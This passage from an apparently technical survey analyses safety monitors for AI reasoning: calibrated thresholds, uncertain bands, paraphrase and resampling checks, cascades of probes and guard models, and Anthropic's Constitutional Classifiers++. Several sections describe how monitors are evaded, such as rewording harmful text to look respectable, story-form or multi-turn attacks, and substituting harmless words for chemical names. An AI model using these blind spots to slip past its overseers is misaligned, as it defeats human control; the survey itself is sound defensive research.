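Here π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B misses 54.1% of harmful items and flags 9.8% of benign ones, while Qwen2.5-32B misses 8.7% and flags 18.6%. With a λ of 10, OLMo's expected loss is lower than Qwen's when 1% of items are harmful (0.15 against 0.19) but over five times as high when half are (2.75 against 0.53).

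These calibration figures are also too imprecise to support a lower limit of 0.01. With an average error of 3.7 percentage points, steps with a *p* of 0.01 could be unsafe 1% of the time or 4%. To find out, someone has to label a random sample of steps that scored just outside the band. If 1% of such steps are unsafe, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none, so finding none would be reasonable evidence that the limit is safe enough.

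For the uncertain band to be useful, a scorer must be less confident when it is wrong, as well as being well calibrated. On Hu's balanced data, a scorer that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but every item would need a check. To test whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident. Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though OLMo had the lower calibration error before scaling. Temperature scaling can't help here, because it leaves the items in the same order of confidence.

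### Confident errors and strict limits on false alarms

Some operators prefer to set a maximum false positive rate rather than assign a weight to each kind of error. They score a large sample of safe items and set the stopping threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied how well classifiers detect unsafe prompts and responses under such a limit, and whether writing out their reasoning before the verdict helps.

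They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on safety data and tested it in both modes:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe items caught at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning improved overall accuracy but made the classifier much worse under the strict limit. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Many of those false alarms had scores as extreme as the correct detections, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded most of the correct detections.

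The researchers traced how this happens by interrupting the classifier's reasoning after each token and prompting it for a verdict. One harmless prompt was a request for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe, but the probability rose to 99% as the classifier wrote about vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes. On average, false alarms in the other datasets also started with a low probability that rose during the reasoning.

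Confident errors are a serious problem for an uncertain band because they never fall within it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a reasoning guard scored 99.8% of cases at 0 or 1, so at most 0.2% could fall between the thresholds, wherever an operator set them.

Guards that give a verdict directly can have a milder version of the problem. Lek and colleagues fed a prompt to several guards one tenth at a time and recorded the score after each addition. The scores often jumped from low to near-certain danger when a suspicious phrase appeared. A monitor that rescores a chain of thought as it grows could make the same jump and skip the uncertain band.

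Asking the classifier to state its confidence in words doesn't solve this. When Chegini and colleagues used QwQ-32B's stated confidence instead of its token probabilities, detection at the 1% limit fell from 30.6% to 10.0% without reasoning, and from 16.8% to 15.5% with it. Models tend to give one of a few round numbers, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better, but the researchers showed this for detecting made-up answers, not for safety. Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's detection rate with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of prompts.

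### What happens as the band widens

Many systems use a fixed margin on either side of a threshold instead of deriving the limits from costs. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested this on whole prompts. A cheap classifier gives each prompt a score, *s*, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), the reverse of the usual scale here. If *s* is within a margin δ of 0.5, the prompt goes to a small neural network. The share of prompts sent on is:

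P(|*s* − 0.5| < δ)

The share of prompts sent on is the area under the distribution of scores between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. The same margin δ can produce very different workloads, depending on where the scores cluster. With a margin of 0.15, the system sent on 1.9% of prompts from familiar sources but 20.3% of prompts from sources absent from the training data.

The most extreme case came from a test on toxic comments, where only 8% of the comments were toxic and the threshold with the best F1 score was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around that threshold covers every score from 0 to 0.30, and the system sent 99.5% of comments for rechecking, including those with a score of 0, the safest possible. A margin of 0.05 would have covered only 0.10 to 0.20. Separate upper and lower limits avoid this problem because an operator can extend the band far towards "unsafe" without also extending it down to 0.

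Majhi and colleagues also varied the margin on attacks disguised with swapped characters, misspellings and invisible symbols. They tried two classifiers that need little compute: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the classes. The miss rates below are calculated from the classifiers' precision and F1 figures.

| Margin | LightGBM: sent on | LightGBM: attacks missed | SVM: sent on | SVM: attacks missed |
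|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 79% | 6.1% | 66% |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 72% | 19.3% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 65% | 35.9% | 42% |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 51% | 54.6% | 26% |

Each widening of the band improved detection, and the gains hadn't levelled off at the widest margin. But LightGBM's scores were poor at identifying which prompts needed the second classifier, which caught 94% of disguised attacks when it handled every prompt. By a rough calculation, sending it a random 34% of prompts would have left about 54% of attacks undetected, only slightly more than the 51% missed with the band.

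These figures conflict with the main results for the same test set, where the system with LightGBM and a margin of 0.15 had an F1 score of about 0.94, compared with 0.43 in the sweep. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The classifiers in the sweep were probably trained only on undisguised prompts, while those in the main results were trained on disguised ones. If so, the sweep shows how a band performs when attackers use a trick that was not in the first classifier's training data.

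At most 60% of attacks from unfamiliar sources received safe verdicts too confident to enter the band, not the 72% that the paper reports. The higher figure counts all 2,307 attacks that the low-compute stages missed, but the second classifier later caught 397 of them, so those must have been inside the band. Even so, the system made so many confident mistakes that no reasonable margin would have fixed it.

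### A middle label instead of a band

Some guards have a label for borderline content. Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" means that reasonable policies could differ. The operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A children's homework service might choose strict mode, and a service for security researchers loose mode. The operator could also send controversial steps to a person or a second check.

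Lek and colleagues used strict mode because it performed best on their datasets, so the calibration error of 13.8% in the table is for that mode. Loose mode might have performed better on a test set with more permissive labels.

A middle label is convenient for an operator who has no labelled data for setting thresholds. But the guard's training determines which cases get the label, so the operator can't widen the class when a miss becomes more expensive. A middle label does keep borderline content apart from a doubtful verdict, which a single score can't do. Here are two invented steps:

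| | P(safe) | P(controversial) | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful verdict | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Borderline content | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If the operator combined these probabilities into one safety score, counting "controversial" as half safe, both steps would score 0.50 and fall in the same band, although a stronger scorer could probably resolve only the first step.

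## Checking uncertain steps by rewording, resampling or regenerating them

A consistency check reruns the operator's existing scorer after changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, and treats disagreement between the results as a warning. The operator can reword the step, resample the scorer's judgement, or have a model write the step again.

### Three procedures and their assumptions

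A paraphrase check scores several rewordings of the doubtful step, as the shed monitor did with the hinge screws. Pan and colleagues base SFCoT's variance rule on the assumption that a genuinely safe statement stays safe when reworded. The check works only if the paraphrases keep the step's meaning and the scorer normally responds to meaning rather than wording.

Resampling asks the same judge the same question about an unchanged step several times. *FACT-E* (2026) applies this to whole chains by asking a model *N* times whether the reasoning is enough to reach the correct answer. Each "yes" counts as the probability the model gave it, each "no" counts as 0, and the score is the average. If four of five runs return "yes" with a probability of 0.9 and the other returns "no", the score is 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.72. The assumption is that a judge's mistakes are random and differ between runs, while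 the correct verdict recurs.

Resampling is pointless for a guard model that gives its verdict as its first word, because the guard's score is already the probability of "safe" and sampling only estimates it. Taking a majority vote is worse, because it makes the verdict look more certain without adding evidence. At a score of 0.58, the majority verdict is "safe" about 71% of the time with 11 votes and about 95% of the time with 101. Resampling makes more sense when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because its reasoning can then cover different points in each run.

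To check a step by regeneration, a model writes its own version without seeing the original, and the system compares the two. This assumes that correct attempts agree and that independent attempts rarely make the same mistake. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic but hard to apply to harmful content. If a step in a plan for getting into a locked shed suggests removing the hinges, a second attempt might well suggest the same thing, and the match wouldn't show whether the advice was safe to give.

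### When judges make the same mistakes

All three checks measure how stable a verdict is, and a wrong verdict can be perfectly stable. Suppose five judges each get 20% of steps wrong and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong about the same step is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

Suppose five judges each err on 20% of steps, and the majority verdict is used. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 6% of steps. If they always err on the same steps, the majority is wrong on 20%, and the four extra judges add nothing. In an intermediate case, all five judges err on the same 10% of steps, and each errs independently on 11% of the rest. Each judge is still wrong on about 20% of steps overall, and the majority is wrong on about 11%.

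Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real panels overlap. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli recorded each judge's errors on 1,000 items, calculated the average correlation between pairs of judges, φ, and used a formula from survey statistics to convert it into a number of independent votes:

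effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges (*k* = 9) and a correlation φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

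The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items but were wrong on 29 of them. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many disputed items and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. But steps in an uncertain band are also likely to include disputed cases. Five runs of one judge should share errors at least as much as Kohli's different models did, since the runs have the same weights, training and instructions.

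A judge can also be consistent because it fails to detect relevant differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separately measures whether a verdict stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter and whether it responds to changes that should. Judges that scored 0.945 for stability scored only 0.319 for responsiveness. They usually detected when a claim became broader but largely missed when it became more definite. A safety judge with that weakness might not distinguish a step that mentions a dangerous method from one that commits to using it, and rewording either step wouldn't reveal the problem.

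Repeating the judgment doesn't remove other biases either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges gave more weight to features such as politeness and formatting than to factual correctness or safety. If a polite tone makes a judge lenient, it will probably do so on every run.

### What repeated sampling changes

Repeated sampling does reveal some noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the model's most common verdict for that question. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions accounted for most of the disagreement. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so the test is more like the steps a monitor is uncertain about than its ordinary traffic. Yagubyan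 randomised the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement reflects a preference for whichever answer came first.

A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. That is a lot of computation for one doubtful step, and it shows only which verdict the judge usually gives. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. An operator could therefore get a stable verdict from 11 runs of one prompt when an equivalent prompt would have given the opposite verdict.

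In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that resampling did little to reduce dangerous errors. They tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. For eight models, the researchers compared a single answer with a majority vote, usually over 20 samples.

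| Information supplied | Accuracy: single | Accuracy: vote | High-risk errors: single | High-risk errors: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Clinicians' notes with a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Voting changed every figure by less than one percentage point. The information supplied made a much bigger difference. The bottom row is a best case, though, because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote their notes. These results suggest that giving a step monitor's judge more of the earlier chain may be a better use of computation than asking it the same question again.

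Wind and colleagues also calculated confidence from the agreement between samples, with 100% meaning that every sample chose the same option. Across all 34 models, with no information supplied, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. In the voting experiment, about three-quarters of the high-risk errors made without supplied information had a confidence of at least 80% (6.9 of the 9.1 percentage points). A consistency check that passed every answer with at least 80% confidence would have missed most of these errors.

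The same kind of error appears in general-knowledge tests, where models answer questions rather than judge the safety of text. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in its default response and in all of 15 random samples. As models got larger, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Better models may therefore make fewer of the mistakes that resampling can catch.

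Tan and colleagues tested a detector that measures disagreement between samples. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are almost inevitable, since self-consistent errors are by definition those on which the samples agree. More informatively, classifiers using the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, though still well above chance.

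The study is more encouraging than Kohli about whether different models make different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two mistaken models can easily differ, while Kohli's task has only two wrong labels per item. A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only one wrong answer, so two judges that are both wrong must agree.

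### SelfCheck and its retest

Regenerating and comparing reasoning steps goes back to Miao, Teh and Rainforth's *SelfCheck* (2023). They found that a language model was poor at spotting its own mistakes when simply asked to check a step, partly because it was likely to repeat them while checking. They hoped that having the model redo the work without seeing the original would make its new errors less like the old ones.

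SelfCheck calls the model separately for each of four stages. In the paper's example, a solution reaches the equation 6x = x² + y², and the next step wrongly rewrites it as (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4.

1. The model describes the purpose of the step, which is to complete the square.
2. It picks out the earlier information that the step depends on, here only the previous equation.
3. It carries out the task from that information alone, and gets a circle with its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 3.
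4. It compares the two results and reports whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it, or isn't directly related to it.

Here the results contradict each other, which exposes the mistake. SelfCheck then combines the results for all the steps into a confidence score for the solution:

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(*c* + 0.3*u*))

Here *c* is the number of contradictions and *u* is the number of unrelated results. A solution with neither scores 1, one contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. Ten unrelated results lower the score as much as three contradictions, so a long, correct solution can get a low score just because its steps could reasonably have gone another way.

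Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler methods on 100 maths questions, using GPT-3.5. The accuracy below is the average of the share of correct solutions a method passed and the share of wrong solutions it caught, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Check each step with one prompt | 57.2% |
| Select the relevant information, then check the step | 63.1% |
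| The same, with a worked example | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | 66.7% |

Regeneration improved on a direct check by 2.5 to 3.6 points. Selecting the relevant information first seems to have helped more, and a monitor could do that without regenerating anything.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues used SelfCheck as a baseline for their Reasoning Safety Monitor. SelfCheck found the first bad step in 33.11% of the 600 faulty chains. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 66.7%, because finding the faulty step is harder than judging whether a solution is correct. The false alarms are more damaging, because SelfCheck flagged 59.07% of correct chains in one dataset and 53.45% in another. An operator who stopped every flagged chain would lose more than half of the correct ones. SelfCheck also doubled the response time on school maths problems.

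Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to regenerated steps that often repeat the original error, which hides it. The results by error type fit this explanation. SelfCheck found 48% of calculation errors but only 9.9% of misinterpretations. Suppose the model misreads "half as many" as "twice as many" in the problem about Natalia's clips. The first stage may describe the step's purpose as doubling April's sales, and the regenerated step will then produce the same wrong number. A digression about the history of paper clips can also pass, because the regenerated step has the same irrelevant purpose. SelfCheck found only 16% of such goal deviations.

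A likely cause of the false alarms is that many steps have more than one valid form. Miao and colleagues give simplifying an equation as an example, and they added the "not directly related" result to allow for such cases. If the comparison stage even occasionally mistakes a harmless difference for a contradiction, false alarms become more likely as chains get longer. Repeated errors can't explain the false alarms, since the flagged chains were correct.

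The retest covered faulty reasoning and did not measure error rates for harmful content, where regeneration might work differently. A safety-trained model might refuse to regenerate a dangerous step once the check had removed the surrounding jailbreak prompt, and that refusal would be a useful signal. But if the selected information still contained the jailbreak text, the model could produce the same dangerous step again.

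### How much rewording moves a guard's score

For the paraphrase check, it matters whether scores vary because a step is dangerous or because the scorer is sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* reports such sensitivity in one guard, which scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both are refusals, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify the second as unsafe.

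The study tested six guards on model responses to prompts from a toxic-language dataset. The table shows, grouped by original score, how often at least one paraphrase moved a response's score across 0.5.

| Guard | Original up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Original 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.1% |
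| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% |

Some of these groups may be very small. Before rounding, the two highest figures in the middle column are 83.33% and 76.92%, which could be 5 out of 6 and 10 out of 13. A flip in the middle column can also be small, since a move from 0.51 to 0.49 counts. Still, for most of these guards, about half or more of the responses in the middle range flipped. If that is normal for uncertain steps, a changed verdict is weak evidence of deception.

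The guard's verdict flipped far more often for low-scoring responses than for high-scoring ones, but this doesn't establish that instability is a sign of danger. The table groups responses by the guard's own score, not by whether they were harmful, and some low scores were probably false alarms. Evidence for SFCoT's rule would have to show that harmful steps vary more than harmless ones with similar scores, and the study doesn't make that comparison.

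Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. A small language model was used to filter these out, but in a test against human ratings, only 64% of the paraphrases it accepted were close enough in meaning to the original. Requiring near-certainty from the filter raised this to 92%, but it then rejected more than nine in ten valid paraphrases. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. In another, a sentence that called for shutting people with mental disabilities out of society scored 0.26, while a paraphrase that recommended separating them for their own protection scored 0.87. The rewording made a harmful idea sound respectable, so averaging the scores would have helped it pass.

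Rewriting responses in legal, Shakespearean, melodramatic or pirate language changed the guards' rating to unsafe for between 6% and 49% of those they had confidently rated safe, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. SFCoT's paraphrases include changes of style, so its false alarm rate could depend heavily on how far the paraphrasing model departs from the original style.

The alarm rate also depends on the score band. Temperature scaling reduced flips in ShieldGemma's middle band from 50% to 3%. Scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change a verdict and must instead have changed which responses fell in the band. An operator who recalibrates a guard therefore needs to set the variance limit again.

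Training can make guards less sensitive to wording, but training for stability alone can make them less accurate. When the researchers trained guards to match the average score of each set of paraphrases, flips became rarer but accuracy fell, because the guards shifted towards rating everything safe. Some stopped giving any confidently unsafe scores. A more cautious target, which usually favoured the lower scores in a set, reduced average flip rates by 45% to 81% and improved accuracy for five of the six guards. With a guard trained this way, a large spread in scores between paraphrases might be a better sign of danger. An operator can test this by paraphrasing a labelled sample of steps from the band and comparing the spread for harmful and harmless steps.

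## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model, and the effect on error rates

Consistency checks often repeat the existing scorer's mistakes. To avoid this, the operator can use a cascade that sends uncertain steps to a different, more capable model. How much this helps depends on which steps the first scorer sends and how accurately the second model scores those steps.

### Adding up the errors of two stages

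An unsafe step can get through a cascade because the first scorer passes it at once, or because the first scorer sends it on and the second model passes it. A safe step can likewise cause a false alarm at either stage. The two error rates are therefore:

misses = unsafe steps passed at once + (unsafe steps sent on × second model's miss rate)

false alarms = safe steps blocked at once + (safe steps sent on × second model's false alarm rate)

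The first line counts shares of all unsafe steps, and the second counts shares of all safe ones. Here is an invented first scorer:

| | Passed at once | Sent on | Blocked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 5% | 30% | 65% |
| Safe steps | 85% | 13% | 2% |

Suppose the second model misses 20% of the unsafe steps it receives and flags 10% of the safe ones. The cascade then misses 5% + (30% × 20%) = 11% of all unsafe steps and wrongly flags 2% + (13% × 10%) = 3.3% of all safe steps. Without a second model, the operator would have to either pass all the uncertain steps or block them all.

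| What happens to the band | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it | 35% | 2% |
| Block it | 5% | 15% |
| Send it to the second model | 11% | 3.3% |

Even a perfect second model would only bring the rates down to 5% and 2%, because it never receives the steps that the first scorer confidently passed or blocked. The published figures for SFCoT don't show how many of its remaining unsafe responses came from confident passes and how many from failures of the paraphrase check.

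With these numbers, improving either stage would help about equally. Halving the second model's miss rate would reduce total misses from 11% to 8%, and halving the share of unsafe steps that the first scorer passes would reduce them to 8.5%. As the second model improves, the first scorer accounts for a larger share of the remaining misses.

The second model's error rates must be measured on steps inside the band, as when setting the band's limits. If it missed 20% of unsafe steps inside the band but only 2% outside it, a test on all unsafe steps would give a miss rate of 7.4%. With that figure, the formula would predict total misses of 7.2% instead of the correct 11%.

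The percentages also don't show how many of the steps sent to the second model are safe. If 1% of 10,000 steps are unsafe, the second model receives 30 unsafe steps and 1,287 safe ones. It catches 24 of the unsafe steps and wrongly flags about 129 of the safe ones. The first scorer blocks another 65 unsafe steps and 198 safe ones without sending them to the second model.

### When a cascade beats the stronger model

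Running the second model on every step takes more compute than a cascade, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. A cascade misses the unsafe steps that the first scorer passes and the second model would have caught, but it catches those that the first scorer blocks and the second model would have missed.

In the example, suppose the second model would have caught half of the unsafe steps that the first scorer passed. The cascade then loses 2.5 percentage points compared with running the second model on every step. It still catches more unsafe steps overall if the second model would have missed more than 3.8% of those the first scorer blocked, because 3.8% of 65% is also about 2.5 points. Adding a weak scorer can therefore improve on a strong model alone if the two make different mistakes.

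Several cascades have been measured, but they all judge prompts, responses, or exchanges (a prompt and its response) rather than reasoning steps. The formulas work for any unit, but the shares of cases passed, sent to the stronger model, and blocked may be quite different for reasoning steps.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that detects prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe scores each prompt, and those scoring between two thresholds go to a language model with written instructions. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone.

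The paper also reports that a cascade beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. This figure and the 8% figure probably come from different threshold settings, because sending 8% of prompts to the stronger model would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if every prompt cost the same to check.

The separate results for the probe and the language models suggest why combining them could work. The table shows the probe the researchers selected for further experiments.

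| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Misses: short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Misses: attacks in long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Misses: attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
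| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Misses: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The probe was better than Flash at detecting known jailbreaks and attacks hidden in long prompts, while Flash was better at detecting attacks that develop over several turns or take the form of a story. But an attack in story form reaches Flash only if the probe is unsure about it, and the probe missed 42.46% of these attacks on its own. The paper doesn't report how often the probe was confident when it missed them. It does say that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

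Flash worked better as the second stage than Pro, the larger language model. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks in every category, and the cascade with Flash did better at every level of cost, even though the estimates understated Pro's cost by leaving out the text it generates while reasoning. Sending more cases to a language model helped only up to a point and then raised the error, as one would expect if the probe is right about some cases that the language model gets wrong.

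"Error" here is a weighted average of all the false alarm and miss rates. The researchers give false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses, because real attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is a serious problem. The published totals suggest an even stronger tilt toward avoiding false alarms, since they fit a calculation in which the two false alarm rates on ordinary prompts get 100 of 114 units of weight and the five miss rates together get 10. A cascade could therefore score better than Flash on this measure while missing more attacks. The paper's introduction says that the cascade has a lower false negative rate than the language model alone, but the graph it cites shows only the weighted error.

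The advantage over Flash is also uncertain. The error bars overlap in most settings, and the researchers drew the curves by trying different thresholds on the test data itself. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one quantity, but choosing the best point on such a curve will still tend to make the cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

### A second stage inside the probe

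The second stage can be part of the same probe as the first. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe that does more computation when it is unsure. It starts with a linear probe's weighted sum of activations and can then add a term based on products of two activations, then one based on products of three, and so on. The added terms let it detect combinations that matter only when several activations are high together.

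The probe converts its running total into a probability that the prompt is harmful, so 1 is unsafe here. It stops as soon as the probability is outside a band centred on 0.5. For example, take a band from 0.20 to 0.80:

| Terms used | Added to total | Total | Probability of harm | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Continue |
| Pairs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 | Continue |
| Triples | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.86 | Stop and flag |

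Calculating every product would be impractical, because a model with 4,000 activations has about 8 million pairs, counting each activation paired with itself. The researchers therefore use a limited number of learned directions in the activations. For the second term, the probe measures how strongly the activations point in each direction, squares these measurements, and adds them up with learned weights. With 64 directions, that takes about 256,000 weights instead of 8 million. For the third term, the probe cubes the measurements instead of squaring them.

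The order of training matters because the probe may stop after any term. Oldfield and colleagues first train the linear part and freeze it, then train the second term to improve on it, freeze that, and do the same for each later term. Training all the terms together would have ensured only that the full sum made sense, and a partial sum might have been a poor basis for a decision.

The tests used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, and activations from four language models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and some categories of harm, using a fixed number of extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. The version that stops early did about as well as the full calculation, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than a linear probe. So the extra terms seem to help little on prompts where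 the linear part is already confident. The linear part and the full calculation may still make the same mistakes on those prompts.

The polynomial terms may make the same mistakes, partly because they all use the same input, the average of the activations over all the tokens in the prompt. If a dangerous sentence barely changes the average of a long text, adding more terms won't help detect it. A separate guard model that processes the text again could still find it. Oldfield and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a language model as the final layer after the polynomial terms.

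### Sending on everything the first stage flags

In the worked example, three-quarters of the steps that the first scorer blocked at once were safe. An operator might therefore want the second model to review the blocked steps too. If its error rates stayed the same, false alarms would fall from 3.3% to 1.5% (15% × 10%). Misses would rise from 11% to 24% (5% + 95% × 20%), because the second model could now pass unsafe steps that the first scorer would have blocked.

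That is probably too pessimistic, since steps with very low safety scores should be easier for the second model to judge. If it missed only 5% of the unsafe steps that the first scorer would have blocked, total misses would be about 14%. The second model can still undo the first scorer's correct decisions, but the design reduces false alarms.

Anthropic uses a version of this design to protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the series of systems that led to it. The older system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Attackers got past it by having Claude replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the response made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers then built an exchange classifier, which checks the response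 in the context of the prompt while Claude is still writing.

The exchange classifier used a lot of compute, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it and sent on only the exchanges the smaller one flagged. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange and flagged about 10% of traffic. If checking one exchange with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system averages about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would have saved little, so the researchers looked for a first stage that used less compute.

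The system uses a linear probe, which for a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with four billion parameters. The last row of this table shows the system's computation relative to that of the oldest system.

| System | Cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
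| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but not all of that saving comes from routing. Replacing the exchange classifier with the first cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Updating the large classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3, so routing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

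During a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. If the probe had blocked them all, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% from earlier published work on such classifiers, but the older system in their own comparison refused only 0.073%, a much smaller improvement. The two intermediate systems both refused less than the final one.

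The evidence on missed attacks comes from people Anthropic paid to look for jailbreaks. A "serious" jailbreak was a single method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final system has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate is very imprecise because it is based on just one success. If the final system and the oldest one were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time. These rates also aren't false negative rates, because one successful method can produce many unsafe responses and most of the attempts failed.

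The second stage doesn't replace the probe's verdict. It combines the logits of the probe and the text classifier:

final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 3 (harmful) and the classifier gives −2 (harmless), the combined logit is 0.75, which still counts as harmful. The classifier's logit would have to be more strongly negative to clear the exchange.

Averaging makes sense because the probe and the text classifier often make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The pair that included the probe also stopped more attacks than the pair of text classifiers and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data, so the margin may be overstated, though equal weights worked almost as well.

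This system comes closer to step monitoring than the cascades for prompts, because the probe produces a new score at every token of the response. It smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the second stage. But the labels refer to whole exchanges, and in the tests an attack counts as stopped if the system raises a flag at any point, even after the dangerous instructions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make attacks look less successful than they were.

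### Learning which cases to send on

Sending a case to a larger model corrects an error only when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. The small model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to which cases these are, because it may be confident about some of them and unsure about cases it got right. Sending on a case it got right wastes computation, and the larger model may get it wrong.

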